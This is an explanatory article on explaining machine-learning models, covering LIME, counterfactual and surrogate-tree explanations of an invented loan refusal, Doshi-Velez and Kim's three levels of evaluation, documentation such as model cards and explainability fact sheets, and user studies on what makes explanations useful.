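# Explainability fact sheets and taxonomies of model explanations

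## What a model explanation is and why claims about explanations are hard to compare

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases, such as diagnosing a patient from their record or deciding whether to approve a loan. A person can read a small model, such as a six-line scorecard, but not a large one. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a well-known image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label a single picture. A printout of every parameter and operation would, as the paper points out, explain the network perfectly in one sense, but it would help almost no one.

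An explanation method is a procedure that produces an explanation of a model, of one of its predictions, or of the data behind it. The explainee is the person who receives the explanation. Researchers call the quality they seek interpretability or explainability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, take it to mean that a system can be explained to people or presented to them "in understandable terms". Most of the difficulty then lies in defining "understandable", and they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive.

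Some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability. Gilpin and colleagues require an explainable model to be interpretable and its explanations to be accurate enough to withstand questions and an audit. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) treat interpretability as a passive trait of a model, while explainability involves an action or procedure that clarifies how the model works. The field generally uses the two words interchangeably, and the difference matters only where an author explicitly draws it.

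### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a random forest, a model that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. One applicant earns £30,000 a year, has three active loans and missed one payment last year. The forest estimates her chance of repaying at 0.41. The bank requires at least 0.5, so it refuses her, and she asks why.

The bank could give her a list of feature importances, which are numbers for how strongly each fact about her counted for or against her:

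- active loans: −0.12
- income: −0.07
- missed payment: −0.04
- six years in the same job: +0.05

A common way to get such a list is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the application and runs each one through the forest. It then fits a simple model, a weighted sum of a few features, to the forest's predictions, with copies that resemble the real application counting for more. The weights of that simple model are the explanation. LIME can also explain predictions about texts, where it alters the copies by removing words, and photographs, where it greys out patches.

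Ribeiro and colleagues use a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism to show that such a list can reveal a problem that test accuracy doesn't. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out test posts, but LIME's list for one post put words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", near the top. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

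The bank could instead tell the woman that she would have been accepted if she had one loan fewer. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the facts would have had to differ for the outcome to differ. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant is refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. Ideally a counterfactual changes as little as possible. There is usually more than one, though. Perhaps the woman would also have been accepted with an income of £38,000, or if she were ten years older, but she can't change her age. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving several counterfactuals and considering whether the person can change the variables involved. A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on the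 facts in the application, but not how the forest works internally. It also doesn't describe the world outside the forest. Paying off a loan will change the forest's decision, but it may not make the woman a safer borrower.

Or the bank could show her a small decision tree that imitates the forest. To build it, the bank runs many past applications through the forest and fits a tree with only two questions to the forest's answers. Under this tree, applicants are refused if they have more than two active loans or an income below £24,000, and accepted otherwise. Suppose this tree gives the same answer as the forest for 92 applications in 100.

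All three explanations give the third loan as a reason for the decision, but two of them conflict on salary. According to the tree, no salary would have helped a woman with three loans, while the second counterfactual shows £38,000 as enough. The bank can check by running the forest on the altered application, and the result shows that the tree is wrong. This is one of the eight cases in a hundred where the tree's output differs from the forest's, and nothing in the drawing of the tree marks it.

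### The basic distinctions

The list and the counterfactual are local explanations because they cover one prediction. The tree is global because it describes the whole model. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) place cohort explanations between these two. A cohort explanation covers a subgroup, such as all applicants under 25. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a local explanation suits a person who wants a particular decision justified, such as a rejected loan application, and a global one suits a scientist or anyone looking for bias. Inferring one from the other is risky because, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn, a feature can matter across the whole model but hardly matter near one case, or the reverse. The woman therefore cannot infer the bank's lending policy from her own list.

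LIME's weighted sum and the small tree are both surrogates, simple models that someone fits to a complex one in order to read them in its place. The counterfactual needs no surrogate, because the forest itself confirms it. All the same, all three explanations are post-hoc, which means that a second procedure, applied to the model that predicts, produces them. (Sokol and Flach describe post-hoc methods as ones where the prediction and the explanation come from different models. That fits surrogates well and counterfactuals rather badly, so "a second procedure" is the safer wording.)

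The opposite of a post-hoc explanation is an ante-hoc one, which comes directly from the model that makes the predictions. If the bank replaced the forest with the two-question tree, the tree would be an ante-hoc explanation. It would look the same as before, but it could no longer misrepresent the model, because it would be the model. The bank might make worse lending decisions with the tree than with the forest.

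A method is model-agnostic if it works with any model. LIME, the imitation tree and a counterfactual search by trial and error are all model-agnostic, because they only have to feed inputs to the model and collect its outputs. A model-specific method relies on the internals of one kind of model. For example, some methods for neural networks compute how sensitive the output is to each pixel of an image, and they need access to the network's parameters to do it efficiently. Sokol and Flach also recognise methods for a whole family of models, such as linear ones. They note that a model-agnostic method has to be post-hoc. Not every post-hoc method is model-agnostic, since the pixel methods are post-hoc but work only on neural networks.

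### Why the claims do not meet

Now imagine that three research groups write up these methods, and that each calls its own method interpretable.

The group with the importance list argues that its lists are sparse, with never more than five features. The group with the counterfactuals showed them to 200 people, who rated them 4.2 out of 5 on average and preferred them to a rival method. The group with the tree reports that it matches the forest on 92% of applications. All three claims may be true, but the bank can't easily use them to choose a method, because they measure different things and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others. A list of five features can be wrong about the model, and a tree can match the model closely but be far too big to read. For example, Gilpin and colleagues describe DeepRED, a method that turns neural networks into decision trees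 that follow the network closely and can be quite large.

User approval is perhaps the most misleading of the three. People tend to favour simple descriptions, and Gilpin and colleagues repeat Herman's warning that researchers who rely on human ratings may build persuasive systems rather than transparent ones. They add that it is unethical to offer people a simplified description to win their trust if they cannot understand its limitations.

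Explanations can be hard to compare even when everyone reports the same seemingly simple count, such as sparsity. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, which are typical past cases that represent a group. A single prototype can carry much more information than a single feature, so three prototypes can take more effort to understand than three features. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues observe that when a method simplifies a model, one can count the parameters it removed, but there is no similar count for a picture or a sentence in plain English. How easy an explanation is to understand also depends on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues think that machine-learning practitioners may cope with a small Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilistic dependencies, while lay people may prefer a few weighted features.

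Gilpin and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Making a surrogate simpler can make it less faithful, so they propose judging a method by the whole curve of this trade-off rather than by one convenient point. This is workable for LIME and the imitation tree, because both have a size and a rate of agreement with the forest. It is hard to see what the curve would look like for a counterfactual.

Real papers are often less careful than the three imaginary ones, which all measured something. In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim found that evaluations of interpretability rested largely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) shows that this is still common. Many of the papers without such validation imply or state that their method is intuitively obvious because its explanations are short or use natural language.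 The study compares an explanation to a signal, because someone has to confirm that the recipient received it and understood it correctly. Asking the experts who helped to build the method isn't enough either, since they can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand it.

The claims are also hard to compare because there is no agreed definition of interpretability. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) criticises the research community for this and lists informal candidates, including the idea that a method is interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. It also cites Murphy, who holds that there will never be a universal mathematical definition. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still calls it an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable. Both papers propose their own formalisations, which for now add to the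 number of competing definitions.

### Documentation as a model

If researchers can't agree on a common measure, they can at least disclose the same facts in the same order. Other parts of machine learning had started to do this by 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its characteristics and test results. A datasheet records why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and processed, and what others should use it for. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a one- to two-page summary of a trained model's intended uses and performance, with separate performance figures for different groups of people. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from IBM, proposes that the supplier of a finished AI service declare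 the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage.

The first two, datasheets and model cards, became popular. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the datasheet and model card papers have more than 2,000 citations each, and that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, has adopted model cards.

None of these documents describes the explanation method. Mitchell and colleagues do list interpretability approaches among the additional details a model card may include, and Arnold and colleagues ask suppliers, "Are the service outputs explainable and/or interpretable?" The bank could answer yes and mention LIME. It could also publish a datasheet for its lending records and a model card for its forest, all honest and complete. The woman would still not know whether running LIME again would produce the same list of importances.

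Two proposals deal with explanation methods directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) aimed to standardise how explanations are tested. They sort evaluations by whether real users do the real task, people do a simplified one, or a formal proxy replaces people, and they ask that a study's claims match its type of evaluation. By that rule, the group with the importance list, which tested nobody, could claim little more than that its lists are shorter than others. Sokol and Flach presented their Explainability Fact Sheet in Barcelona in January 2020 as a standard way to describe explanation methods. The form has 36 fields in five categories, and a method's developers, or anyone else who knows it well, can fill it in. All three groups would have the same fields for how closely an explanation follows the model, how long it is and who has tested it, and a reader could see which fields a group had left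 empty.

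## When an explanation is needed, and three ways to test one

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask when an explanation is needed before they ask how to test one, which makes sense because a test should measure whatever the explanation is for. They define interpretability by what a human can understand, so a model is interpretable only relative to some person. A woman whose bank refused her a loan and the statistician who built the bank's random forest may want different things from an explanation.

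### The argument from incompleteness

Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. People want more from a system than accurate predictions. They also want it to be safe, fair, robust, respectful of privacy and so on.
2. Where such a requirement has a formal definition, engineers can measure it or train for it directly, and nobody has to read the model.
3. Many requirements have no complete definition, so the objective that the computer optimises leaves something out. Neither training nor testing against that objective will then reveal whether the missing part has gone wrong.
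4. A person who sees the system's reasoning can check it against the missing part.
5. So a system needs to be interpretable when the formalisation of its problem is incomplete.

Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial based on the paper, give a medical example. Researchers built models to predict which patients would die, and one rule the models produced was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthmatic patients to be at high risk and treat them aggressively, which is presumably why fewer of them died. The rule is accurate for the hospital records, and testing it on more records of the same kind would only confirm it. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would send home the asthmatics. The hospital needs to know who would be in danger without treatment. The models' objective didn't include that,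 but a doctor who read the rule would see the problem immediately.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's location. Engineers can calculate how far off the estimate may be and reason with the result. The bank's 0.41 is uncertain in the same way. If the forest is well calibrated, about 41 of every 100 applicants with that score will repay, and the bank can set its threshold accordingly. But suppose the woman missed her payment because of a fault in the bank's own payment system. The bank wouldn't want to hold that against her, but nobody thought to record why people miss payments, so the 0.41 doesn't account for the fault, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

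The paper describes five situations in which such gaps arise. In science the goal is knowledge, which nobody can define completely, so the best a scientist can do is ask for explanations and try to turn them into knowledge. In safety work, engineers can't list every circumstance in which a complex system might fail. In ethics, a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode, or nobody may have anticipated a particular bias, such as the gender bias in word embeddings (numerical representations of words), which people discovered only after building them. Objectives can also be mismatched, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Finally, two well-defined objectives may compete, such as privacy and prediction quality, so that somebody may have to settle the trade-off case by case. The label "incomplete"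 fits this last situation rather loosely, since each objective is complete and only the trade-off between them is unspecified.

The fourth step, from a gap in the objective to an explanation that reveals it, is the weakest. It worked for asthma because the reader saw the actual rule and knew enough medicine to object. A person who reads a surrogate checks the surrogate's reasoning, which may not match the model's. The bank's small tree, for example, was wrong about salary. Some gaps leave no trace in an explanation. A list of the features that matter for cholesterol control won't show whether patients take their pills, so it helps only a reader who already has that in mind. Doshi-Velez and Kim are cautious about this step, describing explanations as one way among others to make the effects of such gaps visible.

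### Is incompleteness the right condition?

Incompleteness alone doesn't create a need for explanation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim more or less concede. They name ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that need none. This is either because unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or because people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its flaws. An ad server arguably has a very incomplete objective, since clicks are a poor stand-in for what advertisers or readers want, but a badly chosen ad matters little. Collision avoidance matters a great deal, and engineers surely can't list every situation that two aircraft might get into, but a long record of validation takes the place of an explanation.

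Later in 2017, *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) proposed other conditions. It argues that society obliges a decision-maker to explain when the decision affects somebody else, when there is some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and when there is reason to suspect an error. A casino has no claim to an explanation from a gambler who wins at roulette, because the answer would change nothing. The conditions are matters of degree, so a serious injury that a court could remedy may justify demanding an explanation even when there is little evidence of error. Incomplete specification of the objective is not one of the conditions. It appears only later in the paper, as a reason to choose explanation over two other tools of accountability, statistics on a system's overall performance and mathematical guarantees. That seems a better place for it, because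 it helps to decide which tool to use once there is a reason to hold somebody to account.

It is harder to say whether incompleteness is necessary. Suppose a council pays a school clothing grant to every household with a child at school and an income below £20,000. A program applies this rule, which is all the council wants. A father with an income of £18,500 applies, but a clerk types £28,500, and the program refuses him. The objective is complete, and the program applied the rule correctly to the figures it had. The father still needs an explanation, if only that the program refused the grant because his recorded income is £28,500. Without it, he can't tell that there is anything to correct.

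He may also have a right to contest the refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, as letting people contest certain fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In that summary, the right doesn't depend on how well anyone specified the problem. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study with legal experts, treats understanding how the model works and why it produced a decision as the precondition for contesting that decision. Wachter and colleagues, however, find no explicit link in the law between the right to contest and the duties to provide information.

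Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove a formal version of the father's case in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They assume that the model decides correctly on the features it receives. A person can still contest its decision by proving that the recorded features are wrong, provided the true ones would reverse the outcome.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh reaches a similar conclusion from political philosophy. *The Right to Explanation* bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People who can't avoid an institution with power over them need to be able to represent their interests to it, adapt their behaviour to its rules, and get its mistakes corrected. Her opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the state executes without telling him the charge. The example involves no algorithm, and she says her argument also covers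 ordinary bureaucracies. On this view, people need an explanation because of their position, regardless of the state of the objective.

Treating a wrong income as an incompleteness fits badly with Doshi-Velez and Kim's own distinction between incompleteness and uncertainty, though they could defend it because they list incompletely specified inputs among the places where a gap may lie. The council can check a sample of its records and find that, say, 2% contain a wrong income. The problem is then one of uncertainty, because the council has a number for it. The father would still need his explanation, because the 2% doesn't tell him whether his own record is wrong. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that statistics cannot assign blame or innocence in a particular decision.

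Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. The philosopher Elanor Taylor argues that people's reasons for wanting explanations call for something that is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and she recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. Her objection has some force against the bank's forest, but hardly any against the council's program, where the explanation is one line long. Even if the father has no right to that line, he needs it to get the mistake corrected, so his case is still a counterexample. Incompleteness gives the people who build or oversee a system a good reason to want explanations, but the people it judges can need one simply because the decision about them may be wrong.

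These two needs call for different tests. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (which looks for a few facts that are enough to fix the prediction in similar cases) reveal at most an error somewhere near a person's case. Suppose LIME's list showed that asking for a larger loan would have raised the woman's chances. That looks like a mistake in the forest, but her refusal may still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues would rather show her the data the bank holds on her and let her run the model with other values. A researcher who claims that importance lists help people contest refusals would therefore have to show that people who had the lists got more wrong refusals overturned, not just that they found the lists clear.

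### Real users and the real task

Application-grounded evaluation is the most demanding of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of testing. Domain experts do the task that the explanation is meant to support, or a simpler or partial version that takes less time and so attracts more volunteers. Researchers then measure how well the experts did, for instance whether they found more errors, discovered new facts or discriminated less. A system that gives homework hints passes if students do better in a later exam.

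At the bank, the researchers might give loan officers 40 refused applications, ten of which contain a mistyped figure, and count how many of the ten they catch. Suppose officers who see only the application and the forest's decision catch four on average, and officers who also see LIME's list catch six. The lists help, but it is hard to say whether two extra errors is a lot. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore call for a baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help other people with the same task. A third group of officers might get short notes by an experienced colleague instead of the lists. If they catch nine, LIME's lists bring less than half the improvement that a good explanation can. If they catch only six, the lists are as good as the colleague's notes, and perhaps no explanation would do much better on this task.

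In their summary of the taxonomy, Gilpin and colleagues describe application-grounded evaluation as measuring how well human-generated explanations help other people, which treats the baseline as the thing being tested. A researcher who followed that description would evaluate the colleague's notes instead of LIME.

Application-grounded evaluation gives strong evidence because it tests how well the system does its intended job. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it to researchers with a concrete application in mind, such as helping doctors diagnose a particular disease. It is expensive because trained experts are busy and charge for their time, and because the experiment needs careful design. Without that care, a difference between the groups of officers could be mistaken for an effect of the explanations.

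### Other people and a simpler task

In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They can be members of the public, so researchers can recruit more of them for less money. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it for general questions about explanations, such as which kinds people understand best under severe time pressure, and for cases where the real users are hard to reach. Ideally the result depends only on the quality of the explanation, whether or not the model's prediction was right. That is harder to achieve for a system that produces its own explanations. As Gilpin and colleagues point out, an odd explanation from such a system may mean that the explanation is bad or that the system processed the case oddly.

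The paper suggests three tasks, and all of them work on the loan example.

In a **binary forced choice** test, participants see two explanations of the woman's refusal, say LIME's list and the counterfactual about having one loan fewer, and pick the better one. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this a basic test of face validity made quantitative. If 140 of 200 people choose the counterfactual, the researchers know that people prefer it, but not whether anyone learned anything about the forest. People might have preferred the small tree to both, even though it is wrong about her salary. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that unverified intuition can lead researchers to misunderstand their models, and the votes in this test record such intuitions.

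In **forward simulation**, participants get an explanation and a new input, and predict what the model will output. Suppose they have the small tree and an applicant with one active loan and an income of £26,000. The tree refuses people with more than two loans or an income below £24,000, so a careful reader answers "accepted". The researchers run the forest on the same application and mark the answer right if the forest agrees, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The score depends on how readable the tree is and how closely it follows the forest. A perfect reader would score about 92% on typical applications, since the tree and the forest agree on 92 in 100. That reader would get the woman's application with a salary of £38,000 wrong. The study also needs a group without any explanation, because if the forest refuses 70% of applicants, a person who always answers "refused" will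 score 70%.

A variant of this task is used to test topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. Participants see the model's true output alongside a corrupted version and have to find the difference, which they can do only if they understand what the model produces.

In **counterfactual simulation**, participants get the explanation, the input and the output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Here, they see the woman's application, the refusal at 0.41 and LIME's list. Active loans have the largest negative weight, −0.12, so many will answer "one fewer loan", and running the forest confirms that this works. Others may suggest removing the missed payment. Its weight is only −0.04, and she is 0.09 short of the threshold, so a careful reader would expect this change to fail. The researchers can run the forest to find out.

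This task is unfair if one group gets the counterfactual explanation, because its members can copy the answer. The researchers could ask them about a similar applicant instead. Each of these tasks suits some kinds of explanation better than others, so the result of comparing methods can depend on which task the researchers choose.

### No people

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. The researcher picks a formal property to represent the quality of an explanation, such as the number of features in a list or the depth of a tree, and computes it. For example, a group might show that its two-question trees match the forest on 92% of applications, while a rival's trees of the same size match it on 89%. The test requires little more than computer time and, unlike studies with people, needs no ethics approval.

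The result is only as good as the proxy. Using it assumes that experiments have already shown that people can use trees of this size. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend this level especially for kinds of model that have passed such experiments. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They leave open which proxies suit which real tasks.

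### Matching the test to the claim

They argue that the level of evaluation should match the claim, and compare a mismatch to a paper about reliability that reports only accuracy. Researchers who claim to help with a particular application should test the explanation there, or at least run an experiment with people on a closely related task. If they claim only a better way to optimise a kind of model that counts as interpretable under some definition, they should use a functionally-grounded test, which needs no human participants.

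The rule is easier to satisfy than it looks, because a study can be at the right level and still measure the wrong thing. The group that had 200 people rate its counterfactuals ran a human-grounded study. If it claims that the public understands its explanations, the level fits the claim, but the ratings measure approval and not understanding. A forward simulation with the same 200 people would have tested the claim. (Sokol and Flach's fact sheet later gave validation fields of its own.)

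Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask researchers to describe their work by four items:

1. how the formulation of the problem is incomplete;
2. at which of the three levels the evaluation took place;
3. which features of the task matter, such as whether the explanation is local or global, how severe the incompleteness is, how expert the users are and how much time they have;
4. which features of the method matter.

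Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks. A chunk may be a raw feature, such as income, or something richer, such as a prototype. Researchers should report what the chunks are, how many there are, whether they build on each other, how they combine (for example, by simple addition), and whether the explanation conveys any uncertainty. Chunks build on each other when, for instance, an explanation defines "heavily indebted" as having more than two loans and a missed payment, and then uses that term in its rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer all of these features of tasks and methods as hypotheses about what makes explanations useful, and they expect other researchers to test and extend the list.

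Take the claim "our importance lists make the bank's decisions interpretable to applicants". Suppose the group behind it has run a counterfactual simulation. Its report might then read:

1. **Incompleteness:** the forest predicts repayment, and nobody has written down which reasons for a refusal are unacceptable.
2. **Level:** human-grounded. 200 members of the public each suggested changes to ten refused applications. With the list, 61% of their suggestions reversed the refusal, and without it 38% did.
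3. **Task:** local explanations; moderate incompleteness, since the law forbids some reasons but doesn't list every bad one; readers with no training in lending; two minutes per application.
4. **Method:** raw features, at most five; no chunk builds on another; the weights add up; no sign of how much the list would change if LIME ran again.

The new version is longer and makes a more limited claim. It no longer mentions applicants, because the participants had no loan at stake. It also makes clear that the lists don't show how uncertain they are, which the original sentence hid.

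Only the item on incompleteness causes trouble. The council could report the level, task and method for its one-line explanations, but it would have to write "none" under incompleteness, even though the father needed to be told his recorded income. Asking what the explanation is for and who will use it would cover both his case and the bank's.

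## Whether tests without real users predict results with them

The three levels of testing differ so much in cost that researchers would like to run the cheap tests and skip the expensive one. This is reasonable only if methods that do well on the cheap tests also tend to do well with real users. Otherwise, a good result at one level is no reason to expect a good result at another.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it essential that the levels inform each other, and they leave three questions open, one for each pair of levels:

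1. Which formal proxies are best for which real applications? Perhaps loan officers catch more mistyped figures with shorter lists, or perhaps length makes no difference to them.
2. What does a simplified task have to keep from the real one? A member of the public who simulates the forest has no queue of applicants waiting, and that may or may not change the result.
3. What should a formal proxy take into account if it is to reflect how well people handle an explanation? Five obscure financial ratios may be harder to read than eight plain facts, although a count of features favours the ratios.

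### A matrix of tasks and methods

They would start with a table in which each row is a real task, each column is an explanation method, and each cell records how well people did the task with that method. One cell might record how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. Once enough cells are full, a computer can use matrix factorisation to look for a few hidden dimensions that account for the numbers. Film services use the same technique to predict a viewer's ratings from those of other viewers.

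In this small invented example, the numbers are the extra errors caught per 100 by people who had the explanation, compared with people who had only the model's output.

| Task | Importance list | Counterfactual | Small tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers look for mistyped figures | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Doctors look for wrong diagnoses | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Moderators look for posts that a filter wrongly removed | 6 | 12 | ? |

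In both complete rows, the counterfactual helps twice as much as the list and the tree helps one and a half times as much, so one hidden dimension is enough. Factorisation gives each task a number (2 for the loan officers, 1 for the doctors, 3 for the moderators) and each method a number (2 for the list, 4 for the counterfactual, 3 for the tree). Multiplying a task's number by a method's number reproduces every known cell, and the missing cell should be 3 × 3 = 9. Before testing the tree on anybody, a team building a tool for moderators could expect it to help, though less than the counterfactual.

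Now suppose the researchers add a row for lawyers who look for discrimination in the bank's lending, and the lawyers score 2, 4 and 13. The list and the counterfactual fit a task number of 1, but the tree should then score 3. So each task and each method needs a second number, and a cell becomes the sum of two products:

result for task *i* with method *j* ≈ *t*<sub>*i*1</sub>*m*<sub>*j*1</sub> + *t*<sub>*i*2</sub>*m*<sub>*j*2</sub>

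If the tree has 10 on the second dimension, the lawyers have 1, and all the others have 0, then the lawyers' result with the tree is 1 × 3 + 1 × 10 = 13.

The researchers still have to work out what the second dimension means. Scope is a good guess, because the tree is the only global explanation in the table and the lawyers are the only people who need to understand the lending as a whole. But the lawyers may also have days to study an explanation while the others have minutes, and perhaps a tree becomes more useful with long study. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect such guessing and checking to go on for some time. The checks can be done with few resources, since a human-grounded experiment can vary one factor and keep the rest fixed, for example by giving some participants two minutes with the tree and others an hour.

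The second dimension also undermines the predicted 9. Only the tree scores on it, so the moderators' results with the list and the counterfactual don't show whether moderators resemble loan officers or lawyers on that dimension. Only their missing result with the tree would show this. To predict that result, the researchers would need the moderators' results with another global method.

Cost is an obstacle, because filling each cell requires a study with real users. Doshi-Velez and Kim call for public repositories of suitable problems, like the dataset collections that machine-learning researchers already share. One repository might hold clinical cases in which the system has the patient's record but lacks facts that only the clinician can see. Ideally, each repository would also come with paid experts who have agreed to evaluate methods.

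### What the hidden dimensions might be

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to report four features of the task and five of the method. These features are also their guesses at the dimensions of interpretability.

| | Factor | How it may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Scope | An astronomer who studies galaxy formation needs general patterns, while a refused applicant needs the reasons for one decision. |
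| Task | Area and severity of incompleteness | The gap may lie in the inputs, the constraints, the costs, the model's structure or even the training algorithm. One person may be merely curious about how a self-driving car decides, while another has a list of sensor readings that send it off the road. |
| Task | Time | A nurse at a bedside has to understand the explanation quickly, but a scientist may have hours or days. |
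| Task | Expertise | A clinician can treat autism and ADHD as one group of developmental conditions, and may prefer a larger model that confirms known facts. |
| Method | Form of the cognitive chunks | The units may be raw features, derived ones such as "neurological disorder", or prototypes. |
| Method | Number of chunks | People may cope with fewer chunks when each one carries more information. |
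| Method | Structure | An explanation that builds new units out of simpler ones may limit how much a person has to process at once. |
| Method | Interactions | Some ways of combining chunks, such as adding them up, may come more naturally to people than others. |
| Method | Uncertainty | People may or may not understand measures of uncertainty and random variation. |

If the hypotheses are right, tasks from distant fields can be very similar. Doshi-Velez and Kim group preventing medical errors at the bedside with detecting inappropriate language on social media, because both require a fairly quick decision about one case.

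Four years later, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, listed methods and use cases as the two sides of such a matrix but could fill in very little of it. They sort the methods into eight clusters by the technical question each one answers, such as which features mattered or which training examples did. The use cases include debugging a model and advising people how to get a different decision. A cloud between the two sides of their diagram represents the general lack of established links. The diagram also has connections where Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted scores, so there is nothing to factorise.

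Chen and colleagues also describe how a team could establish a link between tests without users and results with them. The team first narrows the use case from "debug the model" to something specific enough to test, such as "find out whether the model recognises a tennis racket by the person holding it". Next, the team checks that the explanation method meets its own technical objective. It then builds some datasets in which rackets and people nearly always appear together and others in which they don't, so that it can verify which models have learned the shortcut. A program scores how strongly each explanation highlights the person, and the team compares these scores with whether the model learned the shortcut. Finally, data scientists use the explanations to pick out the faulty models. If the program's scores correlated with the data scientists' success, the team has some reason to rely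 on those scores in future. This would show whether the test without users predicts results with them, though only for one use case at a time.

### What makes an explanation slow to use

Several experiments from 2018 to 2022 tested parts of these links. The explanations came from small formulas, a random forest, or researchers who wrote them by hand, and none of the experiments involved a language model.

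*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which kinds of complexity a formal proxy for interpretability should measure. The researchers wrote sets of if-then rules about what an alien likes to eat, or which medicine it needs, so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict the system's recommendation, to check a given recommendation, or to say whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was correct. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take long breaks, so the results describe people who can handle such puzzles.

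Lage and colleagues use "cognitive chunk" to mean a newly defined concept, a narrower sense than Doshi-Velez and Kim's. Each additional chunk slowed people down by about six seconds, and each additional line of rules by about one. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect. A proxy that only counts lines would therefore miss most of the burden of a new concept, which added as much time as five or six lines.

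Contrary to the hypothesis about structure, people were faster with rules that wrote out the full condition wherever it applied than with rules that defined a name for it once, such as "heavily indebted", and then used the name. The difference was about eight seconds for the recipes and thirteen for the medicines. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan, which better highlighting might fix.

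The trends were similar for all three tasks and for both subjects. Of 21 effects that were significant for recipes or medicines, 19 clearly pointed in the same direction for both. This is encouraging for the search for general design rules, but the recipes and medicines were the same puzzles in different words, so the agreement is weak evidence about a doctor with a real patient. None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, so a researcher can count chunks to predict how long people will take, but not whether they'll get the answer right.

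### Simulating a model and catching its mistakes

To learn whether a simplified task predicts results on the task it stands for, researchers have to compare the two. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) did this with photographs of food in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate, and it was right for 75% of the plates. It explained each judgement with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

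In the simplified task, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 other people judged the plate themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 had the recommendation alone, and 18 had no help.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Judging the plate oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredient list (65%) |
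| Preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| More accurate overall | No difference | No significant difference |
| More accurate when the AI erred | No significant difference | Similar plates (63% against 48%) |

People who judged the plates themselves preferred the ingredient lists, which left them less able to notice the AI's errors. A researcher who ran only the simplified task would have missed both results and concluded that people prefer the photographs and that the choice makes no difference to accuracy. The evidence against the simplified task is stronger for preference than for performance, since the two kinds of explanation tied on overall accuracy in both experiments. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results.

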